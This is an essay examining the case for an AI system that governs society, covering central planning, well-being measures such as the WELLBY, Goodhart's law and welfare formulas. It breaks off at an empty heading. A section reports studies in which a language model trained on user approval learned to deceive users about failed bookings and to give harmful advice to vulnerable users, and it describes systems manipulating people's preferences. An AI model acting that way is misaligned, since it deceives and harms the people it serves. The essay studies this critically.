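# Could an AI-managed society maximise well-being and share it fairly? Central planning, accountability and lock-in

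## What an AI-managed society would be, and the argument for one

An AI-managed society is a proposed form of government in which an AI system allocates a society's resources and sets its public policy, aiming to make people's lives go as well as possible and to share the benefits fairly. No country has such a government. The proposal combines two older ideas, central planning and technocracy. Under central planning, a single authority decides what an economy produces and who receives it, whereas in a market these outcomes depend on separate deals between firms and buyers. Technocracy is rule by people with technical expertise. Economists and philosophers debated both ideas through the twentieth century, mostly assuming that the planners would be human, and advances in AI have reopened the debate.

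### Four degrees of delegation

A government can give work to an AI system without giving up the business of governing. It can delegate to four degrees:

1. Advising officials. The system forecasts what a tax would do, or drafts options, and people decide.
2. Applying fixed rules to cases. Legislators write the rule, and the system works out what it means for each applicant or taxpayer.
3. Choosing policies for a goal that people set. Voters or a parliament state what counts as a good outcome, and the system picks the taxes, budgets and regulations that best reach it.
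4. Choosing the goal itself. The system also decides what counts as a good outcome.

An AI manager is a system at the third or fourth degree, one that chooses economic allocations or public policies for a whole society. The dispute is about these two degrees, because the first and second, though they cause other problems, leave policy to people. A system's job title is a poor guide to its degree. For example, Albania's government made an AI system called Diella a minister in 2025, but the title alone doesn't show how much the system decides.

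The line between advice and management can also be unclear. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a democratic socialism in which AI tools lay out policy options that fit environmental and social limits. Laying out options is advice, the first degree. But the paper also suggests that advanced AI might understand human needs better than current institutions do, and anyone who believed this would have a reason to let the system choose among the options too.

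Human supervision is separate from the degree of delegation. The philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows three terms from the debate about military drones and applies them to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", the algorithm selects people for audit only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", it sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations or even summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With the human "out of the loop", nobody reviews the result. Danaher adds that some systems rely on patterns too complex to put into ordinary language, and an official who cannot follow the reasoning is badly placed to overrule it. A government could therefore keep humans in the loop on paper but drift towards leaving them out of it in practice.

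### From Bentham's arithmetic to algocracy

The idea that a ruler might calculate the general good goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, he treated pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the ends of legislation. To value a pleasure, a legislator was to consider how intense it was, how long it would last, how certain it was, how soon it would come, and whether more pleasure or some pain would follow from it. The legislator was also to count how many people it would reach, which extended the calculation from one person to society.

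In Bentham's classic form of utilitarianism, the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's equally. Well-being means how well a person's life goes for that person. Utilitarianism gives a planner something definite to maximise, but it can lead to answers that many people dislike. Suppose one policy leaves three people at levels of 9, 9 and 2 on a well-being scale, and another leaves all three at 6. The totals are 20 and 18, so a utilitarian picks the first, even though it leaves one person far behind. Bentham listed the factors to count but gave no way to measure them.

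The technocracy movement, which Howard Scott led in the United States in the 1930s, wanted engineers to run industry and accounts in units of energy to replace money. Later projects used computers, for instance Chile's Cybersyn, which the coup of 1973 cut short.

The word "algocracy" came from the study of office work. The sociologist A. Aneesh wanted to know what governed people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States, since no bureaucracy supervised them directly across the two continents. In *Global Labor* (2009), he concluded that the software governed them by shaping the work process itself, much as prices govern what people do in a market and legal and rational rules govern what they do in a bureaucracy. Danaher took the term into political philosophy to describe something already common, in which algorithms gather and arrange the data behind public decisions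 and so limit what the humans in the system can do. He said he did not mean machines seizing power for their own ends. Algocracy in this sense is government in which algorithms make, or tightly constrain, the decisions that bind people. It is broader than rule by an AI manager, since a benefits office can be thoroughly algocratic while parliament still sets every policy.

### Max, an AI that runs an economy

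In *Max* (2020), Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagines an AI system called Max that runs an economy. He assumes it has unlimited computing power, to see which problems remain. People still choose what to consume. Parson dislikes having others choose for him, and finds that those who try often get his preferences wrong. He also thinks such choices are too close to basic liberty to give up, and Max needs to observe them to learn what people prefer. Goods are still scarce, so money and prices remain. Firms still exist, and many people still work, though fewer than today.

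Parson considers three designs. Quantity Max is a traditional central planner that calculates perfectly and sends each firm its inputs and an output quota. He rejects it because of a problem that faster computers would not solve. Managers with some discretion, and some knowledge that Max lacks, could meet the quota while cutting quality, skimming off supplies or mistreating their workers. Price Max instead sets every price and lets firms decide what to do at those prices. A manager who finds a cheaper process then raises the firm's profit, so self-interest leads managers to do much of what commands struggled to make them do. But Max must work out from data everything that buyers and sellers would have revealed by bargaining.

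The third design, Pigovian Max, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or a subsidy. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who wanted to tax activities according to the harm they do to outsiders. Economists call such side effects externalities. Suppose a mill agrees to pay 100 for a load of coal, and burning it will do 40 worth of damage to people outside the deal. Max adds a tax of 40 at the point of sale, so the mill buys only if the coal is worth at least 140 to it. Where the side effect is a benefit, as with education or health care, Max pays a subsidy.

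Parson sees two advantages of Max over an ordinary market. It could correct externalities across the whole economy, and it could remove rents, the extra profits firms make when they face too little competition. Firms would then have little reason to spend money building monopolies. States already pursue both aims through environmental taxes and competition law. Parson concludes that Pigovian Max looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a replacement for the market.

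Max could use the same system to redistribute. If it priced every transaction separately, it could estimate the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay. If these were 60 and 100, any price in between would leave both better off, so Max could take 10 of the gap as tax without stopping the sale, or it could set prices to favour poorer buyers and sellers. Charging the poor less is an example of equity, which means giving people what is fair given their needs and circumstances, even if that requires treating them differently, whereas equality means giving everyone the same share or treatment.

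The power to set different prices for different people is dangerous. Parson imagines an earnest planner who has Max tax grumpy people, or people with unpopular religious beliefs, and he writes of "unassailable, individualized tyranny". A system that cannot vary its prices by person would be safer in this respect, but it would lose much of its ability to promote equity.

Max needs a goal as well. Parson suggests that each person might have an AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which learns that person's considered interests and passes on only what the planner needs. Max then combines the results with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's level of well-being into one score for the whole society. Parson's version is broadly utilitarian, with four settings:

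- how strongly the society dislikes inequality;
- how much weight outcomes have at different times;
- how cautious the society is about risk;
- how much things such as a healthy environment count against material consumption.

The first setting could reverse the choice between 9, 9, 2 and 6, 6, 6. Parson wants people to choose the values through legislation, election campaigns or juries of randomly selected citizens. This puts Max at the third degree of delegation. If Max chose its own settings, it would be at the fourth.

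Full automation would change the argument but not settle it. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy with no humans in production or management, and asks whether one plan would run it or whether efficiency would still require competing agents. He takes the economy's objective to be production weighted by the prices humans pay. That objective is easier to state than well-being, but differs from it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* points out that markets allocate by ability to pay, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's need.

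Parson doubts that any country would adopt Max in one step unless an economic crisis weakened the businesses that profit from pollution and monopoly. Small communities might opt in first, or a government might take over planning systems that private platforms had already built. He ends undecided on whether Max would do more good than harm.

### The case for an AI manager

Parson compares Max with markets. The political case for an AI manager rests on a comparison with human governments, whose faults most citizens would recognise. A minister who faces an election in two years has little reason to back a reform that costs money now and brings benefits in twenty. Politicians favour the regions and donors that put them in office, and some take bribes. Even a willing legislature can take years to fix a rule that everybody agrees is broken. Children and people not yet born cannot vote. An AI manager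 would have no election to win and no relatives to enrich. It could in principle weigh everyone's interests in a single calculation, and repeat it whenever conditions changed.

Some of Parson's points about markets also apply here. Human planners had to fix uniform conditions for long periods because they could not keep updating them, whereas Max could adjust them by place and in real time. Handing decisions to an AI system also forces people to write down trade-offs that they now leave vague. Every government budget reflects some view of how much inequality is tolerable, but few governments state it as a number that citizens could debate. The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra has defended a technocracy of AI outright.

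This case is weak because it compares an imagined machine with real ministers. People would build the machine, train it and write its goal, and those people have donors and relatives too. Parson calls capture, in which a group bends the system to its own ends, the biggest risk of Max's goal. Anyone who could shift the goal even slightly in their favour would gain more than any lobbyist can win today, and the system's apparent neutrality might hide the change. So the claim that an AI manager would be impartial has to rest on the process that produces it, not on the machine having no money of its own.

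Good results would not by themselves give the manager a right to rule. Competence is the ability to reach good outcomes, and legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others. An accountant may know far better than her client how to spend the client's money and still have no right to spend it. Danaher sets out an argument from the philosopher David Estlund that seems to derive legitimacy from competence. If public decisions get their legitimacy from their outcomes, and some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes, then decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people make them. The same argument favours an AI manager if an algorithm takes the place of the experts.

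Estlund offered this as a threat to defenders of outcome-based legitimacy, and it has force only if outcomes are all that matters. Danaher thinks procedure matters too. If only outcomes counted, officials could treat a witness cruelly whenever it led to a more accurate verdict. He also thinks procedure alone is not enough, since a respectful process that reliably ends in disaster is no better. On his mixed view, an AI manager needs both good results and an acceptable procedure, and even very good results would not make up for an unacceptable procedure.

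The whole case then rests on seven premises:

1. The manager can measure people's well-being.
2. It can combine their interests in a way that people can defend.
3. It can compute good allocations.
4. It can obtain the knowledge that the computation needs.
5. People will respond as the plan assumes.
6. The manager would be entitled to rule.
7. People could correct its mistakes.

The following sections test the premises in this order. If all seven hold, and the manager would also do better than the governments and markets it replaced, a society would have good reason to put it in charge. But if each premise had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). The chances are surely not independent, since a manager that measured well-being badly would also make mistakes that were hard to notice,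 and each premise can be partly true.

Different designs also depend on different premises. Parson simply assumes the third premise holds for Max. He abandoned Quantity Max because of the fifth, and in discussing the fourth he calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link". *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, from the free-market website Human Progress, objects to Max and two similar schemes on the grounds that property, prices and profit generate the information a planner needs. This objection is strong against Price Max but weaker against Pigovian Max, which lets buyers and sellers set the first price. Parson concedes, however, that they might bargain less keenly, or game the first price, once they knew that Max would adjust the result.

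## What the manager would measure as well-being

A society that asks an AI manager to make people's lives go well has to tell it what a good life is, or let it decide. Philosophers have given three main answers. Hedonists such as Bentham think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

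The manager would assess the same choice in different ways under each of these theories. Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy would rather play video games than go to school. A hedonist manager would estimate how each choice would make him feel over his whole life, including any pleasure that an education would bring him later. A manager that aimed to satisfy desires would have to decide which desires to count: the ones he has now, the ones he will have at thirty, or the ones he would have if he understood the consequences. Parson's Mini-Max, which learns each person's considered interests, would use something like the last. A manager with an objective list would count education as good for him even if he never came to care about it.

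### The experience machine and adaptive preferences

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism with a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If they are right to refuse, pleasure cannot be all that matters.

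A government could try something similar without a tank. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2022) imagines one that puts a happiness drug into the water supply. A hedonist manager would have no objection in principle, provided the drug worked and had no side effects.

Hedonists can reply that people who refuse the machine may simply dislike change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and many wanted to stay. This makes the refusals weaker evidence against the view that only pleasure counts, but it doesn't remove the objection, since many others chose to leave.

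The machine is less of a problem for desire theories, because a woman who wants to write a novel, and only seems to have written one, has not got what she wanted. But Derek Parfit raised a different problem for these theories. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that causes no pleasure but leaves you with a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and then supplies the doses free for life. You now have many strong desires, all satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your life has improved.

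Adaptive preferences are a more common problem. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often stop wanting what they cannot have. A woman whose family never let her study may say, sincerely, that she has no wish to. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and how readily they obey. A manager that took such preferences at face value would need little money to satisfy resigned people, and might spend its budget on people who had learned to expect more.

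The manager could instead discount preferences that grew out of deprivation. But it would need some other standard to identify them, and a manager allowed to dismiss one woman's stated wish as an adaptation could dismiss anybody's. An objective list supplies a standard and also explains what is wrong with the drug and the machine. Its weakness is that somebody has to write it, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

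### Life satisfaction, money and capabilities

The UK government already uses well-being scores to compare some policies, so its methods give an idea of what a manager would have to work with. The Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) relies mainly on the life satisfaction question. Its unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

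The economists Frijters and Krekel (2022), who favour the measure, put a very healthy person at roughly 8 on the scale. They put indifference between living and not living at around 2, so a healthy year is worth about 6 WELLBYs. The Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the bottom of the range is based on the price officials already put on a year of life in good health, and the top comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. An MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, and the Chancellor announced no update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

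Life satisfaction doesn't correspond exactly to any of the three theories. The HM Treasury guidance describes it as a mixture of people's emotions and their judgement of how their lives compare with their aspirations and with others' achievements. A person's score can therefore rise because their life has improved or because they now expect less, so adaptive preferences are a problem for the measure as well as the theory.

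Money measures are closer to desire theories, since they record what people would give up to get something. Economists can infer a value from market prices or from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near a park. They can also ask people what they would pay. Different methods sometimes give very different values. For the company Anglian Water, researchers estimated the harm of flooding from customers' life satisfaction. Converted to money at the Treasury's rate, the harm of sewage flooding outside a home was £16,375 per property, whereas a survey of what people would pay to avoid it gave £7,200. For sewage inside the home, the figures were £145,220 and £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the difference arose partly because the first method used real floods and the survey asked about hypothetical ones. A scheme that cost £10,000 for each home it spared from outside flooding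 would be worth its cost by the first method but not by the second.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed measuring capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be, such as staying healthy, moving about freely or taking part in public life. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Because capabilities depend on real options and not on feelings, a government that measures them can notice that a woman has no access to a school even if she reports high life satisfaction. But capabilities are separate items, and a manager would need to weight them to maximise overall well-being. Sen declined to fix one list or one set of weights for all societies, so the manager would have to get its weights from another source.

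### Two policies compared in WELLBYs

Suppose a city can afford one of two programmes, each costing £10 million. The first gives debt advice to 10,000 people and raises their life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The second makes buses and stations accessible to 600 wheelchair users, who gain a full point each for five years. Leaving aside the discount that economists apply to later benefits, the comparison looks like this:

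| Programme | People | Gain in points | Years | WELLBYs | Value at £13,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt advice | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 4,000 | £52 million |
| Accessible transport | 600 | 1.0 | 5 | 3,000 | £39 million |

Both programmes are worth more than they cost, and debt advice ranks higher. A different price per WELLBY would not change the ranking, since the same price multiplies both totals.

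Adaptation could affect which programme wins. Perhaps the wheelchair users had stopped expecting to travel and had accepted staying at home. If they would have gained 1.5 points without this adjustment, the transport programme would have scored 4,500 WELLBYs and won, even though the buses, stations and journeys would have been the same. A capability measure would record what the 600 people had become able to do, such as taking a job across town or attending a council meeting, however low their expectations had been.

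The total also depends on two assumptions stated in the HM Treasury guidance: that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that one point means the same for everybody. The next section discusses the second assumption and whether large gains for a few people should outweigh small gains for many. The guidance also warns that some benefits hardly register in these scores. A slightly safer road will not show up in anyone's life satisfaction, and knowing that a forest one never visits is still there usually won't either.

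The WELLBY is still useful because it captures loneliness, noise and the misery of unemployment, which market prices mostly miss. Officials who use it as one piece of evidence can investigate results that look odd, but a manager whose goal was to maximise WELLBYs would have no reason to do so.

### How a target spoils a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The idea became known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguished four ways in which this happens:

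- Regressional. Choosing whatever scores highest also means choosing whatever got lucky. Suppose a manager tries a thousand small schemes whose true effects average zero, and the survey errors vary as widely as the true effects. If both follow bell curves, a scheme that seems to add 0.4 points will really add 0.2 on average.
- Extremal. A measure can follow well-being over the ordinary range and lose touch with it at the extremes. Less anxiety is usually good for people, but a population with no anxiety at all would probably be sedated.
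- Causal. The measure and well-being rise together, but pushing up the measure does nothing for well-being.
- Adversarial. People who know about the target manipulate it for their own purposes. A later section deals with the case where they misreport what they want or need.

A hypothetical district of 1,000 people illustrates the causal variant. Average well-being is 6.5, which the survey measures correctly, and a counselling service accounts for 0.3 of those points. The manager closes the service and spends the money on cheerful messages that reach people just before each survey. The messages raise everyone's answers by 0.5 without improving their lives. Well-being falls to 6.2, while the reported score rises to 6.7. Over a year, the manager records a gain of 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million, although the people have lost 300 WELLBYs.

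This can happen without anyone intending deceit, if the manager tries several ways of spending the money and keeps the one that scores best. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed a similar process in the experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users in therapy-style chats to take drugs or steal when they showed that they wanted to. In another test, users could not see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that their booking had succeeded.

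The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to sway, with background details suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while treating the rest properly. In a country of 60 million people, 2% is 1.2 million. A random sample of citizens could easily miss the problem, and the average score would look excellent.

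Williams and colleagues had limited success in fixing this. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so those tests failed as a measure too. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted harm that nobody asked for. But the users were simulated and the model was small even by 2024 standards, so the results don't establish how often a current system would behave this way with real people.

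### Raising satisfaction by changing people

So far the manager has raised the score without improving lives. It could also raise real satisfaction by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility mathematically. The standard model of a decision-making AI system assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. The paper instead lets them change over time, partly in response to what the system does, and examines what the system would do if it maximised satisfaction.

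Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same material +100 each time. The system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Leaving him alone scores zero, while influencing him scores a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. So any system that maximises this total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Bob will be truly satisfied afterwards, though he would have been appalled if asked beforehand.

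Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a class of simple cases. If a person would give sufficiently higher ratings on average after being changed than they could if left unchanged, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always get higher ratings overall by changing them. This is a problem for the political case for an AI manager, which treated long-term planning as an advantage. A minister with two years left has little time to benefit from reshaping what the public wants, whereas a manager that plans for fifty years has plenty. But short horizons also cause problems. A system that optimises only for the next click will serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

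The researchers compared eight objectives the system could be given and found flaws in all of them. Judging outcomes by Bob's original preferences would stop the system from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but if he were already one, it would keep him that way. Judging by his final preferences is worse, since it would reward almost any manipulation that he approved of in the end. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system might work for an app, but an AI manager would set the budgets for schools, housing and broadcasting, so nobody could say what citizens would have wanted without it.

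One of the team's own proposals allows influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing, whatever preferences they might come to have. In the Bob example, only doing nothing passes this test. A government cannot default to doing nothing, because failing to act on poverty or disease also harms people.

Yet a manager could not avoid influencing people's preferences, and perhaps should not try to. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with one another. Even the wording of a question can affect what people prefer. They are more likely to choose a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Schools try to make children fairer and more self-controlled, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. Kanwal and Tran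 conclude that AI developers should control how their systems shape people's values over time, so that people can endorse the changes on reflection and are protected against manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to whole populations, whose values also change between generations and when conditions change suddenly.

Endorsement on reflection is a better test than satisfaction, but Bob the conspiracy theorist might endorse his conversion too. The test is most reliable when the people applying it still have sources of information and argument that the manager doesn't control. Human governments also use propaganda, but an AI manager could tailor it to each person, and might do so without any official having decided to.

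### Values that don't fit on one scale

The difficulties so far concern how to measure well-being, but Tasioulas objects to maximising any single quantity. He thinks that well-being has several parts, such as achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and that morality adds other values, such as justice and charity. He argues that these values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every option against every other. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, but they may still have several good careers open to them, none worse than the rest, and no single best one. If policies are like careers, there may be no best policy for the manager to find.

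He also argues that people care about how a decision is made. A patient wants the most accurate cancer diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A defendant facing prison has reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because the sentence should come from a fellow citizen who can answer for it. He thinks well-being consists largely in taking part successfully in worthwhile activities. A basic income could replace the wages people lose to automation without replacing the worthwhile activity their work gave them. Citizens likewise lose something if they get good policies without taking part in making them, because governing themselves was part of their standing as equals.

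In *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, Scaltsas draws on the Aristotelian tradition and treats choosing one's own good as part of well-being. An AI government that chose for people could give them health care, education, work and housing, which he calls social prosperity, but it could not give them well-being. This objection applies to a manager that assigns people their jobs and homes. It applies less to Parson's Max, which lets people decide what to buy and, mostly, how to live.

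In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that there is no established science of what goal a society should optimise, and that data-driven government tends to neglect friendship, trust, freedom and other things that are hard to measure. Frijters and Krekel would answer that the WELLBY already captures almost everything important to people, including the joy and fulfilment that health measures miss. It does capture more than health measures do, but it counts friendship only through its effect on how satisfied people say they are, so a pill with the same effect would count just as much.

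A better reply from defenders of a single scale is that every budget already trades these values off. A government that spends its last £50 million on a theatre cannot spend it on an intensive care ward. It makes that choice even if nobody writes down how much art is worth a life, and refusing to use numbers can hide a bad choice. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for assessing public spending, likewise puts a price on small changes in the risk of death, on the grounds that leaving them out would treat safety as worth nothing.

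This reply answers anyone who thinks that numbers create the trade-offs, but it does not show that the trade-offs fit one consistent scale. Suppose a country spends £2 million for each life it saves on the roads and £10 million for each life it saves on the railways. It may be making a mistake, or its citizens may think that the state owes more to passengers, who have no control over the train. A manager could not work out which from the budget alone. The UK government tells officials that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, that a project whose priced benefits are lower than its costs may still be worthwhile, and that decision-makers must weigh the other considerations. A manager could do the same by calculating several measures and presenting the options that do well on them, but if people then chose among those options, the manager would again be only an adviser.

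The reply is weakest against the point about participation. A designer could add participation to the scale, so that the manager earned points whenever citizens voted or sat on a panel. If the votes changed nothing, citizens would only feel that they were governing themselves, much as in Nozick's tank. The votes would count only if they bound the manager even when it calculated that people would be happier with something else.

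## How the manager would weigh one person against another

Even a manager that measured well-being perfectly would have to choose between policies that are good for different people. In a society of three people, for example, policy A might give Ann, Ben and Cara well-being of 100, 40 and 10 respectively. Policy B might give them 60, 45 and 25, and policy C might give each of them 38. Which policy is best depends on the social welfare function, and several plausible functions give different answers.

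### Three policies and four formulas

In these formulas, W is the society's score and w₁, w₂ and so on are each person's well-being.

- The utilitarian sum is W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. A point counts the same whoever gets it.
- The prioritarian sum is W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a curve that keeps rising but gets flatter. A point therefore counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If g is the logarithm, a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100.
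- The Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, is W = (w₁^(1−ε) + … + wₙ^(1−ε)) / (1−ε). The number ε (epsilon) expresses how strongly the society dislikes inequality. At ε = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms takes its place.
- Maximin is W = the lowest of w₁, …, wₙ. Only the worst-off person counts. The Atkinson ranking approaches this one as ε grows. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he applied it to income, opportunities and similar goods, not to well-being.

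| Formula | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 130 | 114 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 10.60 | 11.12 | 10.91 | B |
| Maximin | 10 | 25 | 38 | C |

The value of ε determines how many points the society would take from someone at 40 to give one point to someone at 20. For small changes, this number is 2 to the power of ε, which is one at ε = 0, two at ε = 1 and four at ε = 2. Policy A wins if ε is below about 0.51, B wins from there to about 2.01, and C wins above that. Two citizens who both want to help the worse off could therefore disagree about the policy because one would take two points and the other five.

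With the logarithm, the choice of policy also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose researchers had labelled the same lives 100 points higher, so that policy A gave 200, 140 and 110. The sum and maximin would choose as before, but the sum of logarithms would pick A instead of B. A prioritarian manager therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero. On the life satisfaction scale, zero could be the bottom or Frijters and Krekel's point of indifference between living and not living, and somebody would have to decide which.

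### Where maximising and equity part

Maximising total well-being often means distributing money more equally, even if the manager doesn't value equality for its own sake. An extra £1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, £1,000 adds almost ten times as much well-being for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £100,000. If income affected everyone's well-being in the same way and transfers didn't reduce total income, a utilitarian manager would keep moving money until incomes were equal. But transfers can reduce total income, because people may work less if they keep less of what they earn.

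Atkinson applied his formula to incomes, where a high ε can reflect the factual claim that extra money adds less to the well-being of the rich, or the moral claim that well-being matters more when it goes to people who have little of it. A government that doesn't separate these claims could count the same concern twice.

Maximising total well-being no longer favours an equal split when people get different amounts of well-being from the same money. Suppose the manager has £100,000 to divide between Dan and Eve. Dan gets 2√x points of well-being from x thousand pounds. Eve has a disability and spends much of her money on care, so she gets only √x.

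| Rule | Dan gets | Eve gets | Dan's well-being | Eve's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | £80,000 | £20,000 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Sum of logarithms | £50,000 | £50,000 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Maximin | £20,000 | £80,000 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The sum gives Eve less money because her needs are greater. Sen used a case like this against utilitarianism in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). Nozick had earlier imagined an extreme version, a "utility monster" that gains more from any resource than everybody else loses by giving it up. A utilitarian manager would give it everything. Utility monsters don't exist, but a manager that estimated how each citizen responds to money would find many people who differ as Dan and Eve do.

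Maximin protects Eve, but it can require large losses for a small gain. It would replace policy B with one that left everyone at 26, taking 34 points from Ann and 19 from Ben to give Cara one. It also ranks policy A equal to a policy that leaves all three people at 10, because the worst-off person has 10 in both. Parfit's levelling-down objection concerns changes like the one from policy A to 10 for everyone. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that this change would be better in at least one way, although it would help nobody. Prioritarians can avoid saying this because they object to people being badly off, not to the gaps between them. On their formula, a loss that benefits nobody always lowers the score.

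Any method that adds up benefits can let small gains to many people outweigh a large gain to a few. In the earlier comparison, debt advice beat accessible transport by 4,000 WELLBYs to 3,000. Suppose the people in debt start at 6 on the life satisfaction scale and the wheelchair users at 4. Adding logarithms then puts transport narrowly ahead, by 669 to 656, but a few hundred more debt clients would reverse the result. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician called Jones, trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks while millions watch a football match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Most people think the station should rescue him however many are watching, but a sum will give a higher total for continuing the match if the audience is large enough, with or without extra weight for the worse off. A national manager would face this problem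 in practice, because a gain of a thousandth of a point for 60 million people over a year comes to 60,000 WELLBYs.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Bentham told legislators to sum people's gains and losses but, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, he never justified summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

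1. Each person's ranking of risky prospects obeys expected utility theory.
2. The society's ranking obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, the society ranks it higher. This is the Pareto principle applied before anyone knows how things will turn out.

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The numbers come from choices about risk. For example, Ann's worst outcome could be set at 0 and her best at 1. If she is indifferent between a steady job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

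Harsanyi proved that a society that satisfies all three premises must rank policies by a sum of people's VNM utilities, each multiplied by some fixed weight. An example shows why other formulas fail. Programme X gives Ann a utility of 90 and Ben 10, programme Y gives Ann 10 and Ben 90, and programme Z gives both of them 49. A planner who adds the logarithms of these utilities prefers Z to X and Z to Y. By the second premise, it must also prefer Z to tossing a coin between X and Y. But the toss gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 50 each, so they both prefer it to Z. The planner would be overruling everyone, which the third premise forbids.

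The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that combines everyone's preferences. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post argues that people who dislike adding utilities, usually because of utility monsters, should learn to accept it, because a system that did anything else might make a choice that was bad for everyone.

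This overstates the case, because choosing Z is bad for everyone only until the coin lands. After that, either Ann or Ben would have had 10. Greaves notes that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise. She also cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. Two people may both welcome a bet only because each overestimates their own chance of winning.

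The theorem also does little to determine the weights. A society could multiply Ann's utility by a thousand and Ben's by one and still satisfy every premise. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers is itself meaningful. One remedy, relative utilitarianism, rescales everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists several sets of axioms that lead to this rule. The rule gives everyone the same range of influence, but it also treats someone who would mildly prefer a park to a clinic as having as much at stake as someone who will die without the clinic.

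### Fair chances and the meaning of the numbers

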